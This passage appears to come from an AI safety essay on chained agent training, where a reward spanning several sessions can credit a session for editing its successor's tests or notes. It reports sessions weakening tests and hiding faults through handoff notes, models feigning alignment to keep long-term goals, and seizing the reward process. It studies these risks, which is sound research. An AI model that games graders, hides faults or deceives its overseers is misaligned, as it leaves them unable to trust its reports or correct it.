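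This is right about the gradient, but a reset changes which behaviour the gradient can strengthen. In a single context, the agent at step 50 can still see what it did at step 10 and why. After a reset, it has only the notes and files the earlier session left, so chain reward acts on that session through them. In deployment, sessions also pass notes and files to one another, to other models and to people.

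The length of the episode also matters. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve. They find that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to recover the reward it loses by exerting each one. A session that changes its successor's tests or instructions is in a similar position. Suppose rewriting the standing instructions lowers session 1's own reward by 0.1 and raises the reward of every later session by 0.03. With three later sessions, the total gain of 0.09 is smaller than the loss, but with four, the gain of 0.12 is larger.

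Carroll and colleagues consider a simple setting in which one irreversible action changes a person's preferences. They prove that if the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could otherwise, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

A longer horizon can also discourage influence, because the reward then reflects later harm. Their example is clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the user's trust. A recommender rewarded only for the next click will use it, but one rewarded over a longer period may not. Similarly, training on a longer chain can penalise a shortcut that helps session 2 pass but breaks session 6, provided the grader detects the damage.

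### Shared weights and flawed graders

The writer and reader of a handoff have the same weights and, under chain reward, the same reward, so it may seem that there is nobody to manipulate. If weakening the tests earns more reward, the successor could weaken them even without a note from its predecessor.

But two sessions with the same weights can behave very differently when their contexts differ. In the test-repair experiment, each model read notes it had written itself, and Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the faults with those notes, compared with about 3% without them. A handoff can therefore bring out behaviour that the same model otherwise almost always avoids. If that behaviour raised the graded result, chain reward would credit the handoff for it.

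The strongest practical objection is that the problem lies in the grader, not the chain. Chain reward strengthens DOCUMENT if the grader measures the user's real need, while a bad grader lets agents cheat even within one session. On this view, developers should fix the grader and can then use chain reward safely.

Developers should fix the grader first, but the way training assigns credit determines which of the grader's flaws a model can learn to exploit. In MONA's coding task, the same flawed reward led to trivial tests only when training credited earlier steps with reward from later ones. Switching from per-session grading to chain reward can therefore lead a model to exploit flaws that were harmless before.

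The grader is also harder to fix when sessions have legitimate reasons to change the tests. Carroll and colleagues describe an equivalent problem with human preferences. Judging a system by people's current preferences can reward it for changing them, while judging it by their initial preferences can lock in views they would have outgrown. Similarly, if the grader runs the tests as each session finds them, earlier sessions can gain by weakening the tests, but if it runs only the original tests, it will fail a session that correctly updates an outdated one. Developers can keep the tests outside the chain and update them by hand, but somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate.

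### Goals that reach past the chain

The argument so far concerns behaviour that earns reward within a chain. A further claim is that chained training produces a model that cares about what happens after the last graded session, such as whether the project continues or whether later copies of itself do well. Events after training on the chain ends cannot affect the update, so such a goal would have to arise indirectly.

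Carlsmith distinguishes two ways training could give a model a goal that extends beyond the current episode. In one, the goal happens to go with high reward. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might come to want gold coins over all time. This leads to the same actions as wanting coins only in the current episode, as long as the model never has to choose between coins now and coins later.

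Training could also extend the goal's reach because doing so raises reward. Suppose a model understands how its training works, and its short-term goal earns less than full reward. If the goal reached further into the future, the model would have a reason to score well now, so that training would leave the goal intact for later. Carlsmith is unsure whether gradient descent could find this change, because it proceeds by tiny steps that each have to improve reward. He compares it to making tiny changes to the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. Such changes seem unlikely to make the man care mainly about the distant future, but Carlsmith doesn't rule out that gradient descent could extend a model's goal this way.

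#### Why a goal might extend further anyway

Goals do not have time limits by default, so a model that learns to solve the problem in front of it has no obvious reason to stop caring about it when the episode ends. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post collecting arguments on this subject, adds that a goal without an end date is simpler. For example, "collect stamps" takes less to specify than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". Even if the model does learn a time limit, it may measure that limit in steps or tokens, which may not match the calendar time at which the episode ends.

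Chained training adds another reason, because an agent may not know whether another session will follow. Suppose writing a handoff lowers a session's reward by 0.1 and raises the successor's reward by 0.3 if there is one. Writing it then increases total reward on average whenever the chance of a successor is above one third. Above that threshold, training would teach the agent to write a handoff every time, even in the last session, where it has no benefit. The agent might learn this only as a habit, but such training also wouldn't penalise a goal with no natural end, such as leaving things in good order for whoever comes next.

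#### Why training might remove it

Training does penalise a long-term goal when pursuing it reduces reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes for a mathematics problem and spends them writing an appeal for the world to solve it within the next century. That might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but the model scores badly.

Developers can create such conflicts on purpose. With chained agents, they could make clear to an agent that no session will follow, then penalise any effort it spends on a successor. Carlsmith expects this kind of training to be most useful before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals might give the rewarded answer to protect those goals.

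### What longer training episodes change

Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to longer episodes. Training that rewards a model for the consequences of its actions over a month still doesn't directly reward caring about anything later, and it still penalises giving up reward within the month. A chain reward likewise extends the span that training covers from one session to the whole chain, but doesn't directly reward anything after the chain ends.

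Carlsmith nevertheless thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, which would also help it pursue longer-term goals. He has a vaguer intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year might more easily start to care about the indefinite future, but says he can't see how to justify it. *Scheming AIs* suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming. Longer episodes also create a risk even if the model's goals don't extend past them. Carlsmith notes that a model seeking only reward within a month-long episode could gain from seizing control of the reward process if this increased its reward before the month ended.

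Grading sessions separately does not avoid the problem if the grader scores them on predicted results. In an example from *Non-myopia stories*, an agent adds one feature to a program per episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent that learns to make the same forecast will choose features for their long-term effect on growth, even though each episode is short. Carlsmith adds that such judgments may be worse than real outcomes at separating good long-term goals from bad ones. An evaluator might see that a plan will help a company over three years but miss the harm it will do to others. A handoff reward based on the project's predicted success would have the same weakness.

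### The recent debate about long-horizon training

Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that tasks such as running a company for a long time have great economic value, and that gaining resources and power helps an agent do them well. He thinks enough reinforcement learning on such tasks is likely to create coherent agents with long-term goals, most of which would pretend to be aligned so that they could keep those goals until deployment. Once a model does this, he argues, rewarding its results no longer corrects its goals. In early 2024, Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, estimated a 20% to 25% chance that this would be catastrophic. He still considers it his most serious concern, although he says developers have not yet done much training of this kind.

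The step about pretending to be aligned seems the most questionable. It may hold for most possible agents with long-term goals, but developers start from a model that has learned from human writing and often from earlier safety training. Such a model might learn to run a business well and still let people correct it.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, was less worried when he spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. He expected reinforcement learning to cover periods of a week or a month at most. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to seek a high score within that period, while a motive to take over the world would require a much longer horizon. He accepted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, but did not expect it by default.

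In both views, the risk depends on the length of training tasks, but calendar time may be a poor measure of that length. Hubinger's example of a task that would select for power-seeking is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business. A simulation can fit months of trading into a much shorter run, so a model could learn to plan over months without training on month-long rollouts.

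Chain reward may also weaken a pressure that would otherwise keep a model's aims narrow. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 forum post, asks whether a reward-seeking model would pursue reward only for the current episode or also for other copies of itself. It gives the narrower motive a 55% chance, partly because agents working on a shared codebase will probably earn reward for their own subtasks, so helping other copies would lower their scores. Under chain reward, however, helping the next copy raises a session's own return. Training would penalise such help only when it went to copies outside the chain. If training chains never affected one another, a model that sought reward for every copy could score as well as one that sought it only for its own chain.

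Evidence on how reinforcement learning affects power-seeking is still limited and mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model trained with rewards from automatic checks, for behaviour that would serve many different goals, such as acquiring resources or resisting oversight. The rate of this behaviour was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, 46.1% near step 200 and 11.8% at the end. A larger model in the same family started at 35.5% and finished at 22.4%. The exact rates are uncertain because the model used to judge the answers agreed only moderately with other judgments. The results count against a steady rise in power-seeking, but the study did not test the long real-world tasks that worry Hubinger.

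A goal can also outlast a chain without any change to the model's weights. When a user in Liang and colleagues' experiments asked an agent to "prioritize speed here", a judge model classified between 77% and 99% of the resulting notes as standing goals, depending on the model that wrote them. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the current task. A later session that loads such a note starts with a goal the user never meant it to have, even if training never rewarded anything past the end of a chain.
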